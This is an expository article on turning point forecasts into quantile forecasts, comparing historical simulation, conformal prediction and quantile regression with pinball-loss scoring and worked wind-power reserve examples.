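# From point forecasts to quantile forecasts: historical simulation and quantile regression compared

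## Point forecasts, quantile forecasts and the pinball loss

A point forecast is a single number that predicts a future value, such as next month's sales, tomorrow's peak demand, or the output of a country's wind farms at noon. A quantile forecast is a value that the outcome should fall below with a given probability, so the outcome should be below the 10% quantile forecast one time in ten. The 10%, 50% and 90% quantile forecasts together give a range of outcomes with probabilities, whereas someone with only a point forecast has to guess how far off it might be. Two simple methods produce quantile forecasts from a record of past point forecasts and outcomes. Historical simulation adds quantiles of past errors to the new point forecast, and quantile regression fits a separate line from forecast to outcome for each quantile.

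Suppose a grid operator has a forecast of 20 GW of wind power for noon tomorrow. If wind delivers only 17 GW, the other 3 GW has to come from somewhere else at short notice. Operators therefore hold reserve, which is spare capacity arranged in advance to cover the gap between forecast and reality. How much they need depends on the likely size of the forecast error, which the 20 GW figure doesn't show. A little reserve is enough if forecasts are usually within half a gigawatt, but not if errors of 5 GW are common. National Grid ESO's *NIA Project Annual Progress Report Document* (2022), from the company that then balanced Britain's grid, uses "overholding" for keeping too much reserve, which wastes consumers' money, and "underholding" for keeping too little, which leaves the system exposed in risky periods. NESO's *Balancing Reserve Guidance Document* (2025), from the same operator under its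 present name, describes separate upward and downward reserves, which control engineers can call on when wind output stays below or above the forecast, respectively.

The right amount of reserve varies a lot from day to day. ESO (2024) described an older practice of drawing up lookup tables before each season from three years of data, so that the basic upward requirement varied only with the time and type of day. The newer models estimate several quantiles of risk from current conditions, and their recommendations range from 400 to 4,000 MW. Australia's market operator, AEMO, builds a quantile into its rules. Under its *Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024), staff forecast how far supply will exceed demand in each region, estimate a margin that the forecast error should stay within 95% of the time, and may declare a lack of reserve when forecast reserves are smaller than that margin.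 Raising the 95% level would cause more false alarms and lowering it would increase the risk of cutting customers off, so AEMO must review it at least once a year.

When costs are known, they determine which quantile to use. Suppose each GW of reserve costs 1 unit to hold, whether or not it runs, and each GW of uncovered shortfall costs 4 units. Another GW of reserve is worth buying if the chance of needing it exceeds 25%. The operator should therefore buy reserve until wind has a 25% chance of falling short of the amount relied upon, which is the 25% quantile of wind output. If that quantile is 18 GW, the operator counts on 18 GW of wind and holds 2 GW of reserve. Real reserve decisions need this probability first, but they also depend on other factors. *Weibull-Stationary Stochastic Differential Equations for Conditional Long-Horizon Wind Power Forecasting* (2026) lists contractual obligations,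 response times and the tendency of deficits to cluster in time among the things that a probability alone leaves out.

### Adding the range afterwards

Quantile forecasts can come from a new model built to produce them or from postprocessing, which converts existing point forecasts into quantiles without changing the model that made them. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, between methods that learn uncertainty as part of the forecasting model and methods that add it to an existing model's predictions.

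Often there is no choice, because the person who needs the quantiles does not own the model. Electricity traders commonly rely on the free demand forecasts that grid operators publish, as Chęć, Uniejewski and Weron (2026) note in *From biased point forecasts of electricity demand to accurate predictive distributions*. These forecasts can have systematic errors, and an earlier German study that they cite used simple regressions to cut the forecasts' mean absolute error by as much as 37%. Although outsiders cannot rebuild the operator's model, they can download its past forecasts, compare them with actual demand, and learn from the errors.

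Even people who own the model may prefer to postprocess its forecasts. Forecasting software often reports an uncertainty range, but the range tends to rest on the assumptions that the model is correct and that its errors are independent and normally distributed with constant spread. When these assumptions fail, the range can be too narrow, according to Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026) in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*. Postprocessing also adds little computing time. In the paper's timings on monthly series, fitting and running ARIMA, a standard time-series model, took 1.1 seconds per series. Historical simulation added 0.2 milliseconds and quantile regression added 0.12 seconds.

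A method that uses only the point forecast lacks the information to distinguish a calm 20 GW day from a stormy one. The British models can distinguish them because they also use wind speed, temperature and time of day. In ESO's examples, the recommended reserve was about 700 MW above its baseline at one point on a stormy day and about 650 MW below it on an ordinary spring evening.

### Errors, quantiles and nine days of wind

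Write *f* for the point forecast and *y* for the outcome. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast:

$$e = y - f$$

A positive error means that the forecast was too low, so for wind the dangerous errors are negative. Some sources use the opposite sign. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, subtracts the outcome from the forecast. AEMO does the same, so the Australian rule uses the upper end of the error distribution to guard against a shortage. With the error defined as outcome minus forecast, the same 95% margin would be at the 5% quantile.

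The τ-quantile of an uncertain quantity is the value that the quantity falls below with probability τ, where the quantile level τ is between 0 and 1. If the quantity is discrete, there may be no such value, and the usual convention is to take the smallest value x for which the probability of an outcome at or below x is at least τ. A quantile forecast estimates a quantile of a future outcome. Two quantile forecasts form a prediction interval. For example, the range between the 10% and 90% quantile forecasts should contain the outcome 80% of the time.

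A postprocessing method estimates all of this from a calibration sample, a set of past pairs of forecast and outcome. The sample is also called a calibration window when it moves forward in time, adding new days and dropping old ones. The invented sample below covers nine past days of wind power. It is far smaller than anyone would use in practice, but readers can check every calculation by hand.

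| Point forecast (GW) | Outcomes on three days (GW) | Forecast errors (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9, 10, 11 | −1, 0, +1 |
| 20 | 18, 20, 22 | −2, 0, +2 |
| 30 | 27, 30, 33 | −3, 0, +3 |

The forecasts are unbiased, since the errors average zero at each level. But the errors spread out as the forecast grows, with the largest error always a tenth of the forecast.

### Scoring one quantile

Judging a quantile forecast is less obvious than judging a point forecast. If the 25% quantile forecast was 18 GW and the wind delivered 21, nothing went wrong, as the outcome ought to exceed that forecast three times in four. The pinball loss handles this by charging different rates for misses on the two sides. For a quantile forecast *q* at level τ and an outcome *y*, it is

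$$L_\tau(q, y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1 - \tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

At τ = 0.25, the pinball loss is 0.25 for each GW the outcome is above the quantile forecast and 0.75 for each GW it is below.

Now suppose that tomorrow's wind output is equally likely to be 16, 18, 20, 22 or 24 GW. The chance of 16 or less is 20% and the chance of 18 or less is 40%, so the 25% quantile is 18. A forecaster who names 18 pays 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 if the outcome is 16, nothing if it is 18, and 0.25 × (2 + 4 + 6) = 3 over the three higher outcomes together. That makes 4.5 over five equally likely cases, or 0.9 on average. The other candidates all do worse:

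| Quantile forecast *q* (GW) | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pinball loss at τ = 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

The reason is general. Raise *q* by a tiny amount. Whenever the outcome lies below *q*, which happens with some probability *F*(*q*), the loss grows at the rate 1 − τ. Otherwise it shrinks at the rate τ. On average the loss therefore changes at the rate

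$$(1 - \tau)\,F(q) - \tau\,(1 - F(q)) = F(q) - \tau$$

This is negative while *q* is below the true quantile and positive once *q* is above it, so the average loss is smallest where *F*(*q*) = τ. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) gives the same result for any continuous distribution and its practical use, which is to estimate a quantile from data by finding the value that minimises the average pinball loss over the sample.

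The reserve problem turns out to be the same calculation. With wind distributed over those five values and the costs given earlier, holding no reserve costs 4.8 units on average, holding 2 GW costs 3.6, and holding 4 GW costs 4.0. These are exactly four times the pinball losses for relying on 20, 18 and 16 GW. (The match is exact because the five outcomes average 20, the point forecast. Otherwise the two would differ by a constant, which does not affect the choice.)

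Gneiting shows that a score can rank a poor forecaster above a good one when it does not match the quantity being forecast. In a simulation of 100,000 days of a volatile asset price, one forecaster knew the true process and reported the correct mean every day, while a "pessimist" always answered 0.05. The pessimist had the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. Absolute error is twice the pinball loss at τ = 0.5, so it rewards the median, which in that skewed distribution was less than half the mean. A user who inherits a point forecast may well not know whether it is meant as a mean, a median or something else. Historical simulation and quantile regression can both be used without this information, because both learn from past data where the forecast tends to lie relative to the outcome.

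### Scoring the whole distribution

A single quantile says little about the rest of the distribution, so comparisons between methods usually average over many levels. The standard summary is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Its original definition measures the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, added up over all possible values. A lemma in *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) shows that this equals twice the pinball loss integrated over all levels, which leads to an easy approximation with *M* evenly spaced levels:

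$$\text{CRPS} \approx \frac{2}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} L_{\tau_i}(q_{\tau_i}, y)$$

Zaborowski and colleagues use the 99 quantile levels from 0.01 to 0.99, a common choice. *CRPS Learning* (2021) notes that such a grid lets evaluators score methods that produce quantiles but not a full distribution. Lower scores are better, and they are in the units of the outcome, here GW.

A point forecast can be treated as a distribution with every quantile at *f*. Its pinball loss, averaged over all levels, is then half the absolute error, so the factor of two makes the CRPS equal to the absolute error. A point forecast and a full set of quantiles can therefore be compared on the same scale. In the five-outcome example, the point forecast of 20 GW has an average CRPS of 2.4 GW, while the true quantiles average 1.6 GW. The one-third reduction comes entirely from describing the spread, since the centre of the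 forecast is the same.

An average over levels can hide poor performance at the level a particular user needs. One method may have a better CRPS than another and still be worse at the 5% quantile. A 99-level grid also leaves out quantiles below 1% and above 99%. An operator who sizes reserve at one level should also check the pinball loss at that level.

### Coverage and sharpness

The pinball loss and the CRPS both combine coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a prediction interval, with sharpness, the narrowness of the interval. It helps to consider the two separately. Besher and colleagues treat reliability and sharpness as complementary, and neither is enough alone. An interval from 0 to 40 GW contains all nine outcomes in the wind sample but is useless for planning, while an interval 0.1 GW wide is sharp but misses nearly every outcome.

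Coverage also doesn't measure the size of a miss. An outcome 0.1 GW outside the interval counts the same as one 5 GW outside, although only the larger miss causes grid operators serious trouble. For this reason, *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift* (Costilla-Enriquez, Weng and Ortega-Vazquez, 2026), which studies the Texas grid, also tracks the average deviation left over once the reserve has run out. The pinball loss also reflects the size of a miss, because it grows with the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

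Coverage can be unconditional or conditional, and much of the disagreement between historical simulation and quantile regression comes from this distinction. Unconditional coverage is the share of all outcomes that fall inside the interval. Conditional coverage is that share within a given kind of case, such as summer days, evening hours or high forecasts. Forecasts can have good unconditional coverage but very poor conditional coverage. For example, a forecaster could reach 80% unconditional coverage by issuing an extremely wide interval on eight days out of ten and an extremely narrow one on the other two.

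Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues faced this choice when adjusting their reserve intervals. They could pool all hours, which steers the overall miss rate towards its target, or adjust each hour of the day separately, which matches how the Texas operator buys reserve. Separate adjustment provides the hourly reliability the operator needs, but it uses only each hour's own outcomes, so it controls that hour's miss rate less tightly over any finite period.

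On the nine wind days, a rule of thumb that puts 2 GW on either side of every forecast gives intervals that contain seven of the nine outcomes, counting those on the edge as inside. That is 78%, close to the nominal 80%. The intervals contain all three outcomes at a forecast of 10 GW, where half the width would have been enough, and all three at 20 GW, but only one of three at 30 GW. An operator who checked only the overall figure would find nothing wrong, and on one of the three windiest days would have been 1 GW short.

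## Historical simulation: adding past error quantiles to the forecast

The 2 GW in that rule of thumb was a guess. Historical simulation takes the number from the record of past errors instead. For a quantile level τ and a new point forecast *f*, the steps are:

1. Compute the error, outcome minus forecast, for every case in the calibration sample.
2. Sort the errors from lowest to highest.
3. Find the τ-quantile of the sorted errors.
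4. Add it to the new forecast.

In symbols, with *n* past errors and *Q*<sub>τ</sub> for their sample τ-quantile,

$$\hat q_\tau = f + Q_\tau(e_1, \dots, e_n)$$

Historical simulation adds the same offset to high and low forecasts, which is right only if the errors have the same distribution for both.

On the nine wind days, the sorted errors are −3, −2, −1, 0, 0, 0, +1, +2 and +3 GW. The exact position of a quantile in this list depends on a convention. Zaborowski and colleagues put the τ-quantile at position 1 + (*n* − 1)τ and interpolate between neighbouring errors. For nine errors and τ = 0.2, that is position 2.6, six tenths of the way from −2 to −1, so the offset is −1.4 GW. The 80% quantile is at position 7.4, which gives +1.4 GW. A forecast of 10 GW therefore gets an interval from 8.6 to 11.4 GW, and a forecast of 30 GW gets 28.6 to 31.4 GW. The interval should contain 60% of outcomes,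 and it contains five of the nine in the sample, or 56%.

### Nine definitions of a sample quantile

Other conventions give other offsets. SAS's *Sample quantiles* (2017), a guide from the statistical software company, compares nine definitions that Hyndman and Fan catalogued in 1996. Three of them work by rounding, and the other six interpolate. SAS uses Definition 2 by default, while the free statistics language R uses Definition 7, the one in the calculation above. Eurostat's *Detailed algorithms* gives the formulas behind Definitions 6 to 8. On the nine wind days the results are:

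| Definition | Position of the τ-quantile | 20% and 80% offsets (GW) | Past days inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (SAS default) | *n*τ, rounded up if not whole | −2.0, +2.0 | 7 of 9 |
| 6 | (*n* + 1)τ | −2.0, +2.0 | 7 of 9 |
| 7 (R default) | 1 + (*n* − 1)τ | −1.4, +1.4 | 5 of 9 |
| 8 | 1/3 + (*n* + 1/3)τ | −1.8, +1.8 | 5 of 9 |

Moving this calculation from R to SAS would widen the interval from 2.8 to 4 GW with the same data. Statisticians have not agreed on which quantile definition is best. According to R Project documentation, Hyndman and Fan recommended Definition 8, and Makkonen and Pajari argued for Definition 6 in 2014. The choice usually matters little with 100 or more observations, according to SAS, but extreme quantiles can still differ because values in the tails are fewer and farther apart.

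Under all of these definitions, the offset stays between the lowest and the highest past error, so no quantile forecast can lie further below the point forecast than the largest shortfall in the calibration sample.

Uniejewski and Ziel (2025), in *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction in enhancing day-ahead electricity*, apply historical simulation to German forecasts of demand, wind and solar power. They keep a separate set of errors for each hour of the day, from a window that reaches back 364 days. The window has to end two days before the target day, because the forecaster works at the start of the following day, before its outcomes are known.

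They also need quantiles for combined quantities, such as the demand left over after wind and solar power. For these they take the quantiles of the combined forecast's past errors. Combining the separate quantiles of demand, wind and solar would assume that all three forecasts miss in the worst direction at once. The errors of the combined forecast already reflect how often the separate errors cancel out.

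### Constant bias and skewed errors

Because the errors keep their signs, historical simulation corrects a constant bias automatically. Suppose a forecaster adds a constant *b* to every forecast, past and new. Every past error falls by *b*, so the τ-quantile of the errors also falls by *b*, and the two changes cancel:

$$(f + b) + \big(Q_\tau(e) - b\big) = f + Q_\tau(e)$$

If the wind forecasts had all been 1 GW higher, at 11, 21 and 31 GW, the offsets would be −2.4 and +0.4 GW instead of −1.4 and +1.4. The forecast of 21 GW would get an interval from 18.6 to 21.4 GW, the same as the forecast of 20 GW did before. This correction for bias can be large. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, simulated a forecaster with a bias of one standard deviation of the noise. One step ahead, nominal 80% intervals based on the model's own formula contained 59% of outcomes,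 compared with 78% for intervals based on past error quantiles. A bias that grows with the forecast or varies with the season does not cancel in this way.

Keeping the signs of the errors also preserves their skewness. At a second invented site, storms occasionally force turbines to shut down. Its nine errors are −7, −5, 0, +1, +1, +2, +2, +2 and +4 GW. They average zero, but the two largest are shortfalls. Definition 7 puts the 10% quantile at −5.4 GW and the 90% quantile at +2.4 GW, so a forecast of 20 GW gets an 80% interval from 14.6 to 22.4 GW. The interval extends more than twice as far below the forecast as above it. A normal distribution fitted to the same errors has a standard deviation of 3.6 GW and would put both limits 4.6 GW from the forecast, which makes the lower limit too high and the upper limit too high as well.

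### From telephone lines to value at risk

W. H. Williams and M. L. Goodman proposed the method in 1971, though not under its present name. As Chatfield (1998) describes in *Prediction Intervals*, they split a series in two, fitted a model to the first part and forecast the second. Then they moved one observation from the second part to the first, refitted the model and forecast again, repeating this to collect out-of-sample forecast errors. Their data included monthly numbers of business telephone lines in service, where the errors resembled a skewed gamma distribution more than a normal one. They took the interval limits directly from the percentiles of the errors, so they didn't have to choose a distribution, and the results were promising.

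Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, wrote that the procedure was so tedious that no applications seemed to have appeared since 1971. Chatfield attributed this to the computers of the early 1970s, which could not handle so much refitting.

Gardner also distrusted the normal distribution. On 111 series from a forecasting competition, nominal 95% intervals that assumed normal errors contained only 79% of later outcomes. An earlier study of 1,001 series had found no distribution that fitted the errors reasonably well. Gardner skipped the refitting, measured the variance of the model's fitted errors at each horizon, and widened the intervals with Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the share of outcomes far from the mean for any distribution with finite variance. This raised coverage to 96%, but a bound based on the variance alone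 gives symmetric limits and cannot reproduce skewness. Anyone who postprocesses published forecasts can now avoid refitting, because the archive already contains the forecasts.

The name "historical simulation" comes from banking, where the method is used to estimate value at risk, a quantile of a portfolio's possible losses over a period such as the next day. Losses should exceed the one-day 99% value at risk on only one day in a hundred. *Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models Using Historical Data* (Hendricks, 1996), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, compares several ways to estimate it. Some assume that changes in value are normally distributed and multiply an estimated standard deviation by a fixed number. Historical simulation instead uses the percentiles of past outcomes. With 500 days of data, the 99% value at risk is the sixth-largest loss, because 1% of the sample, or five losses,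 should exceed it.

CFA Institute's *Evaluation of Value at Risk Models Using Historical Data* (1997), a summary of that study, explains that the "simulation" consists of asking how the portfolio would perform if the market behaved exactly as it did in the past. In the terms used here, the bank's point forecast is that the portfolio will keep its value, so the forecast errors are the simulated daily gains and losses. *PostForecasts.jl* (Lipiecki and Weron, 2025), a paper on a software package for postprocessing, traces the term to the early 1990s and reports that nearly 75% of banks were still using the method in 2005, although more advanced ones had appeared by then.

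Hendricks also describes a trade-off in choosing the window length. A window of 125 days picks up recent changes in risk, while one of 1,250 days estimates the percentiles more accurately. With the short window, the 99% value at risk shifted very abruptly. One percent of 125 days is little more than one day, so a single bad day can move the estimate when it enters or leaves the window.

Weighted variants reduce that trade-off by giving recent errors more weight without discarding old ones. A common scheme multiplies an error's weight by a constant λ, slightly below 1, for each day of age. The analyst sorts the errors as before and moves up the list until the accumulated weight reaches a share τ of the total. Hendricks used weights of this kind to estimate standard deviations, with λ between 0.94 and 0.99. An error's weight halves in 69 days when λ is 0.99 and in 11 days when λ is 0.94.

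When weights decay quickly, only a few recent errors have much influence. With a decay factor of 0.94, the newest error has 6% of the total weight, so if yesterday's shortfall was the worst in the window, it becomes the 5% quantile by itself. Filtered historical simulation, another variant, first rescales past errors to account for the difference between volatility then and now.

### Conformal prediction with absolute errors

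Conformal prediction developed separately, in machine learning, and its basic version differs from historical simulation in only one step. It discards the signs of the errors. (Williams and Goodman had already discussed absolute errors too, according to Zaborowski and colleagues.) To get the 5% and 95% quantile forecasts, the method finds the 90% quantile of the absolute errors, then subtracts it from the point forecast for the lower limit and adds it for the upper one. Uniejewski and Ziel give the general formula:

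$$\hat q_\tau = f + \operatorname{sign}(\tau - 0.5)\; Q_{|2\tau - 1|}\big(|e_1|, \dots, |e_n|\big)$$

The level |2τ − 1| is the coverage of the symmetric interval that has the τ-quantile as one of its ends.

Zaborowski and colleagues, like Lipiecki and Weron, print different levels, 2τ below the median and 2(1 − τ) above it, while defining *Q* as the ordinary sample quantile. Under that definition, the 5% quantile forecast would use the 10% quantile of the absolute errors instead of the 90% quantile, and the offsets would shrink towards the tails. The printed formula is correct only if *Q* means the value that the absolute errors *exceed* with the stated probability.

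At the stormy site, the absolute errors in order are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5 and 7 GW, and their 80% quantile is 4.4 GW. For a point forecast of 20 GW, the two methods give:

| Method | 10% quantile (GW) | Median (GW) | 90% quantile (GW) | Past errors below, inside and above the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 14.6 | 21.0 | 22.4 | 1, 7, 1 |
| Conformal prediction, absolute errors | 15.6 | 20.0 | 24.4 | 2, 7, 0 |

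Both intervals contain seven of the nine past errors, close to the nominal 80%. But an operator who relied on the conformal 10% quantile would have been short on two days out of nine, about twice as often as intended. Both papers point out that the ends of the interval can be treated as quantiles only if the errors are symmetric, so that the misses divide equally between the two sides.

The conformal median is always the point forecast, so a constant bias also remains in the conformal forecast. For the wind forecasts that were all 1 GW too high, the 60% conformal interval around 21 GW runs from 19.2 to 22.8 GW, although the outcomes centre on 20 GW.

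When errors are symmetric, dropping their signs lets each past error help estimate both tails. Uniejewski and Ziel recommend the symmetric version when there is no strong evidence that forecasts err in one direction.

The main attraction of conformal prediction is a guarantee that holds for any sample size. It requires the errors to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling the past and future errors would not change their joint probabilities. The newest error is then no more likely than any other to be the largest, or the third largest. Among *n* past absolute errors and one new one, the new one is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 ranks. Therefore, if |*e*|<sub>(*k*)</sub> is the *k*-th smallest past absolute error,

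$$P\big(|e_{\text{new}}| \le |e|_{(k)}\big) \ge \frac{k}{n+1}$$

The two sides are equal when there are no ties. To guarantee coverage *c*, the forecaster picks the smallest *k* that is at least *c*(*n* + 1). With nine errors and 60% coverage, *k* is 6, and the sixth-smallest absolute error in the original wind sample is 2 GW. Interpolation with Definition 7 gives 1.8 GW, slightly less than the guarantee requires. At 95% coverage *k* would be 10, but there are only nine errors, so no finite interval has the guarantee. The argument does not depend on the forecasting model or the shape of the error distribution.

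The same reasoning works for signed errors. Without ties, a new error falls below the *k*-th lowest past error with probability *k*/(*n* + 1), which is the rule in Definition 6. Historical simulation is a form of conformal prediction that keeps the signs of the errors. Lipiecki and Weron describe it that way, and their package runs both methods with the same underlying model.

### Correct average coverage for any forecasting model

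Exchangeability is hard to defend when errors are ordered in time and bad days cluster. Lee and Scholtes prove a result for historical simulation that allows errors to depend on one another, but it rests on three premises and holds only as the sample size goes to infinity.

The data must be stationary and ergodic. Stationary means the probabilities governing a stretch of the series do not depend on when the stretch begins. Ergodic means averages over a single long record converge to their true values. Trends and seasonal cycles violate these assumptions, so Lee and Scholtes advise removing them first, for example by differencing the series or seasonally adjusting it.

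The forecasting rule must use a fixed number *w* of the latest observations, in the same way each time. If *z<sub>t</sub>* stands for everything observed at time *t*, including any predictors, the error of a forecast made *h* steps ahead is

$$e_{t+h} = y_{t+h} - g(z_t, z_{t-1}, \dots, z_{t-w+1})$$

Since the same function *g* applies to every stretch of stationary data, the errors are also stationary and ergodic. Refitting the model on all the data so far would change *g*. The parameter estimates would improve as the record grew, so the early errors would come from a less accurate model than the current one. The theorem therefore does not cover Williams and Goodman's original procedure, which adds an observation at every refit, or an archive of published forecasts if the operator upgraded its model along the way.

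The last premise is that the error distribution is smooth near the τ-quantile, with a positive, finite density there. Otherwise, a range of values might qualify as the τ-quantile, and a tiny error in the estimated probabilities could change the estimate a lot.

Under these premises, the sample quantile of past errors converges to the true quantile. By ergodicity, the share of past errors at or below any given value converges to the true probability. At a value slightly above the true τ-quantile, that probability is more than τ, and at a value slightly below, it is less than τ. In a large enough sample, the observed shares at these two values are also above and below τ, so the sample quantile lies between the two values. Both values can be chosen arbitrarily close to the true quantile, so the sample quantile converges to it, and the coverage of the interval converges to its nominal level.

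None of the premises requires the forecasting model to be accurate. A poor model produces larger errors, which widen the intervals. Suppose the forecast had been 20 GW on all nine wind days. The 20% and 80% offsets would be −9.4 and +8.2 GW, and the interval from 10.6 to 28.2 GW would contain five of the nine outcomes, as many as before, but would be more than six times as wide.

Lee and Scholtes tested the method on inflation-adjusted exchange rates between the dollar and nine other currencies. Economists disagree about whether these rates return to a long-run level or wander without limit, so nobody can be sure which model is right. Each forecast used 120 months of data and a simple model in which rates partly revert to their average. The 80% intervals for the next month contained between 76% and 84% of outcomes for every currency. Intervals based on quantiles of the past exchange rates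 themselves, without a point forecast, contained only 38% to 68%. The point forecast helps because the rates drift slowly and it moves the interval along with them.

The theorem concerns only unconditional coverage. Lee and Scholtes regard this as the method's major limitation, because the intervals depend on past observations and other predictors only through the point forecast at their centre. In the exchange-rate data, a test that also checks whether misses are independent over time rejected the intervals in a few cases, even though average coverage was close to its target.

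Lee and Scholtes suggest that the intervals will also be correct conditionally if the point forecasts are unbiased given the predictors. Their proof uses a stronger condition, stated in an appendix, that the remaining noise is independent of the predictors. The nine wind days show why unbiased forecasts are not enough. The interval of 1.4 GW on either side of the forecast contains all three outcomes at 10 GW but only one of three at each of 20 and 30 GW, an imbalance like that of the 2 GW rule of thumb. With thousands more days like these, we could estimate the common offset more precisely, but the imbalance would remain.

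## Quantile regression: fitting a separate line for each quantile

Quantile regression can correct that imbalance because it lets the offset change with the forecast. It predicts the τ-quantile as a straight line in the point forecast, with a separate intercept *a* and slope *b* for each quantile level:

$$\hat q_\tau = a_\tau + b_\tau f$$

Ordinary regression picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors, which estimates the mean outcome for each forecast. Quantile regression picks the line with the smallest total pinball loss over the calibration sample:

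$$(a_\tau, b_\tau) = \arg\min_{a,\,b} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_\tau(a + b f_i,\; y_i)$$

The average pinball loss is lowest at the true quantile, so this line estimates the τ-quantile of the outcome for each forecast if that quantile is a linear function of the forecast.

*Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) introduced the method. The sample quantile is the single number with the lowest total pinball loss, and the paper extended this idea by replacing the single number with a linear model. Historical simulation is essentially the single-number case. If the slope is fixed at 1, the loss depends only on the gap between each past error and the intercept, so the best intercept is the τ-quantile of the past errors. Quantile regression estimates the slope as well.

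Koenker and Hallock (2001), in *Quantile Regression*, describe the criterion as an asymmetrically weighted sum of absolute errors. At the 80% level, each GW an outcome lies above the line counts four times as much as each GW it lies below, which pushes the line up towards the higher outcomes.

### Fitting the nine wind days

On the nine wind days, the 80% line is 1.1 times the forecast. On the three days with a forecast of 10 GW, wind output was 9, 10 and 11 GW. The best single number for those days at the 80% level is 11 GW, because only two thirds of the outcomes are at or below 10. The same reasoning gives 22 GW for a forecast of 20 and 33 GW for a forecast of 30. All three values lie on one straight line, so that line has the lowest possible loss at each forecast.

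By symmetry, the 20% line is 0.9 times the forecast. The median line is the forecast itself.

| Point forecast (GW) | Outcomes (GW) | 20% to 80% interval, historical simulation (GW) | 20% to 80% interval, quantile regression (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9, 10, 11 | 8.6 to 11.4 | 9 to 11 |
| 20 | 18, 20, 22 | 18.6 to 21.4 | 18 to 22 |
| 30 | 27, 30, 33 | 28.6 to 31.4 | 27 to 33 |

The quantile regression band is 1 GW on either side of a 10 GW forecast and 3 GW on either side of a 30 GW forecast, which matches how the errors spread out. Its coverage is harder to judge. The band should contain 60% of outcomes, but it contains all nine if outcomes on the edge count as inside and only three if they don't. Three outcomes per forecast are too few to separate nearby quantile levels, so the 70%, 80% and 90% lines are all 1.1 times the forecast.

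### In-sample loss favours the line

At the 80% level, the fitted line has an average pinball loss of 0.400 GW on the nine days. The +1.4 GW offset from historical simulation has a loss of 0.524 GW. The best constant offset is +2 GW, with a loss of 0.511 GW.

This comparison is biased in favour of the line. A constant offset is a line with a slope of 1, and quantile regression searches over all lines. Its loss on the calibration sample therefore can't be higher than that of any constant offset, even if the forecast carries no information about the size of the errors.

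A fairer test leaves out one day, estimates the quantile from the other eight, scores it on the missing day, and repeats this for all nine days:

| Method at the 80% level | Average loss on the days used for fitting (GW) | Average loss on the days left out (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression line | 0.400 | 0.756 |
| Historical simulation, Definition 7 | 0.524 | 0.689 |
| Best constant offset | 0.511 | 0.689 |

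The ranking reverses because nine days are too few to estimate a slope well, even though the spread in this sample does grow with the forecast. The line does worse mostly because of one day, when the wind delivered 33 GW. Without that day, the highest remaining outcome at a forecast of 30 GW is 30 GW, and the 80% line drops to that value. The omitted day then adds 2.4 GW to the line's loss, more than a third of its total over the nine days. The best constant offset also drops, from 2 GW to 1 GW, but the same day adds only 1.6 GW to its loss.

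### Finding the line with a linear programme

Least squares has a formula for the best coefficients. The pinball loss has a kink at zero, so quantile regression needs a search. The standard approach splits each residual, the gap between the outcome and the line, into a positive part and a negative part:

$$y_i - (a + b f_i) = u_i^+ - u_i^-, \qquad u_i^+ \ge 0, \quad u_i^- \ge 0$$

The problem is then to choose the coefficients and the parts that minimise

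$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\tau\, u_i^+ + (1 - \tau)\, u_i^-\right]$$

On the day with a forecast of 30 GW and an outcome of 27, the 80% line is at 33, so the residual is −6. A positive part of 0 and a negative part of 6 give a weighted sum of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. Parts of 1 and 7 also differ by −6, but their weighted sum is 0.8 + 1.4 = 2.2. Raising both parts by the same amount always increases the sum, so at least one part is zero for each day at the minimum, and the sum over all days equals the total pinball loss.

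This is a linear programme, which minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. The nine wind days give nine equations and 20 unknowns (two coefficients and 18 parts). If a linear programme of this kind has a solution, at least one solution is at a corner of the region that the constraints allow. Here each corner corresponds to a line through two data points with different forecasts, so one could find a best line by trying every such pair and keeping the line with the lowest loss. The nine-day sample has 27 such pairs, but 364 days, all with different forecasts, would have 66,066.

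Solvers avoid most of that work. The simplex method moves from one corner to a better neighbouring one, which here means swapping one of the two points. *Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2017) reports that interior-point methods, which move through the inside of the region, have gradually replaced simplex, and that very large problems have shifted attention to gradient descent. Historical simulation only sorts one list of errors, which helps explain why it ran hundreds of times faster when Zaborowski and colleagues timed both methods.

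In the 18th century, Boscovich and later Laplace fitted lines by minimising the sum of absolute residuals while forcing the residuals to average zero. Edgeworth dropped that constraint in 1888 and gave an algorithm that anticipated the simplex method. The method then received little attention until the 1950s, when researchers recognised the problem as a linear programme. All of this work concerned the median. As far as Koenker knows, nobody had seen that other quantiles might be interesting until he and Bassett began exploring them in the mid-1970s.

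### What the fit balances

Two properties of the fitted line follow from the minimisation. First, the total loss is at its minimum only if neither raising nor lowering the whole line would reduce it. As with a single quantile forecast, this requires

$$\text{share of outcomes below the line} \;\le\; \tau \;\le\; \text{share on or below the line}$$

For the 80% line on the nine days, these shares are 67% and 100%. The gap is usually much smaller. Koenker notes that a line with two coefficients normally passes through no more than two data points, so with 364 days the share below the line is within about half a percentage point of τ. (One sentence of his survey swaps the shares of positive and negative residuals, but the bound he gives is correct.)

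The best constant offset has this property too, but the interpolated offset from historical simulation can narrowly miss it. With the interpolated offset of +1.4 GW, only seven of the nine outcomes (78%) are on or below the 80% quantile forecast.

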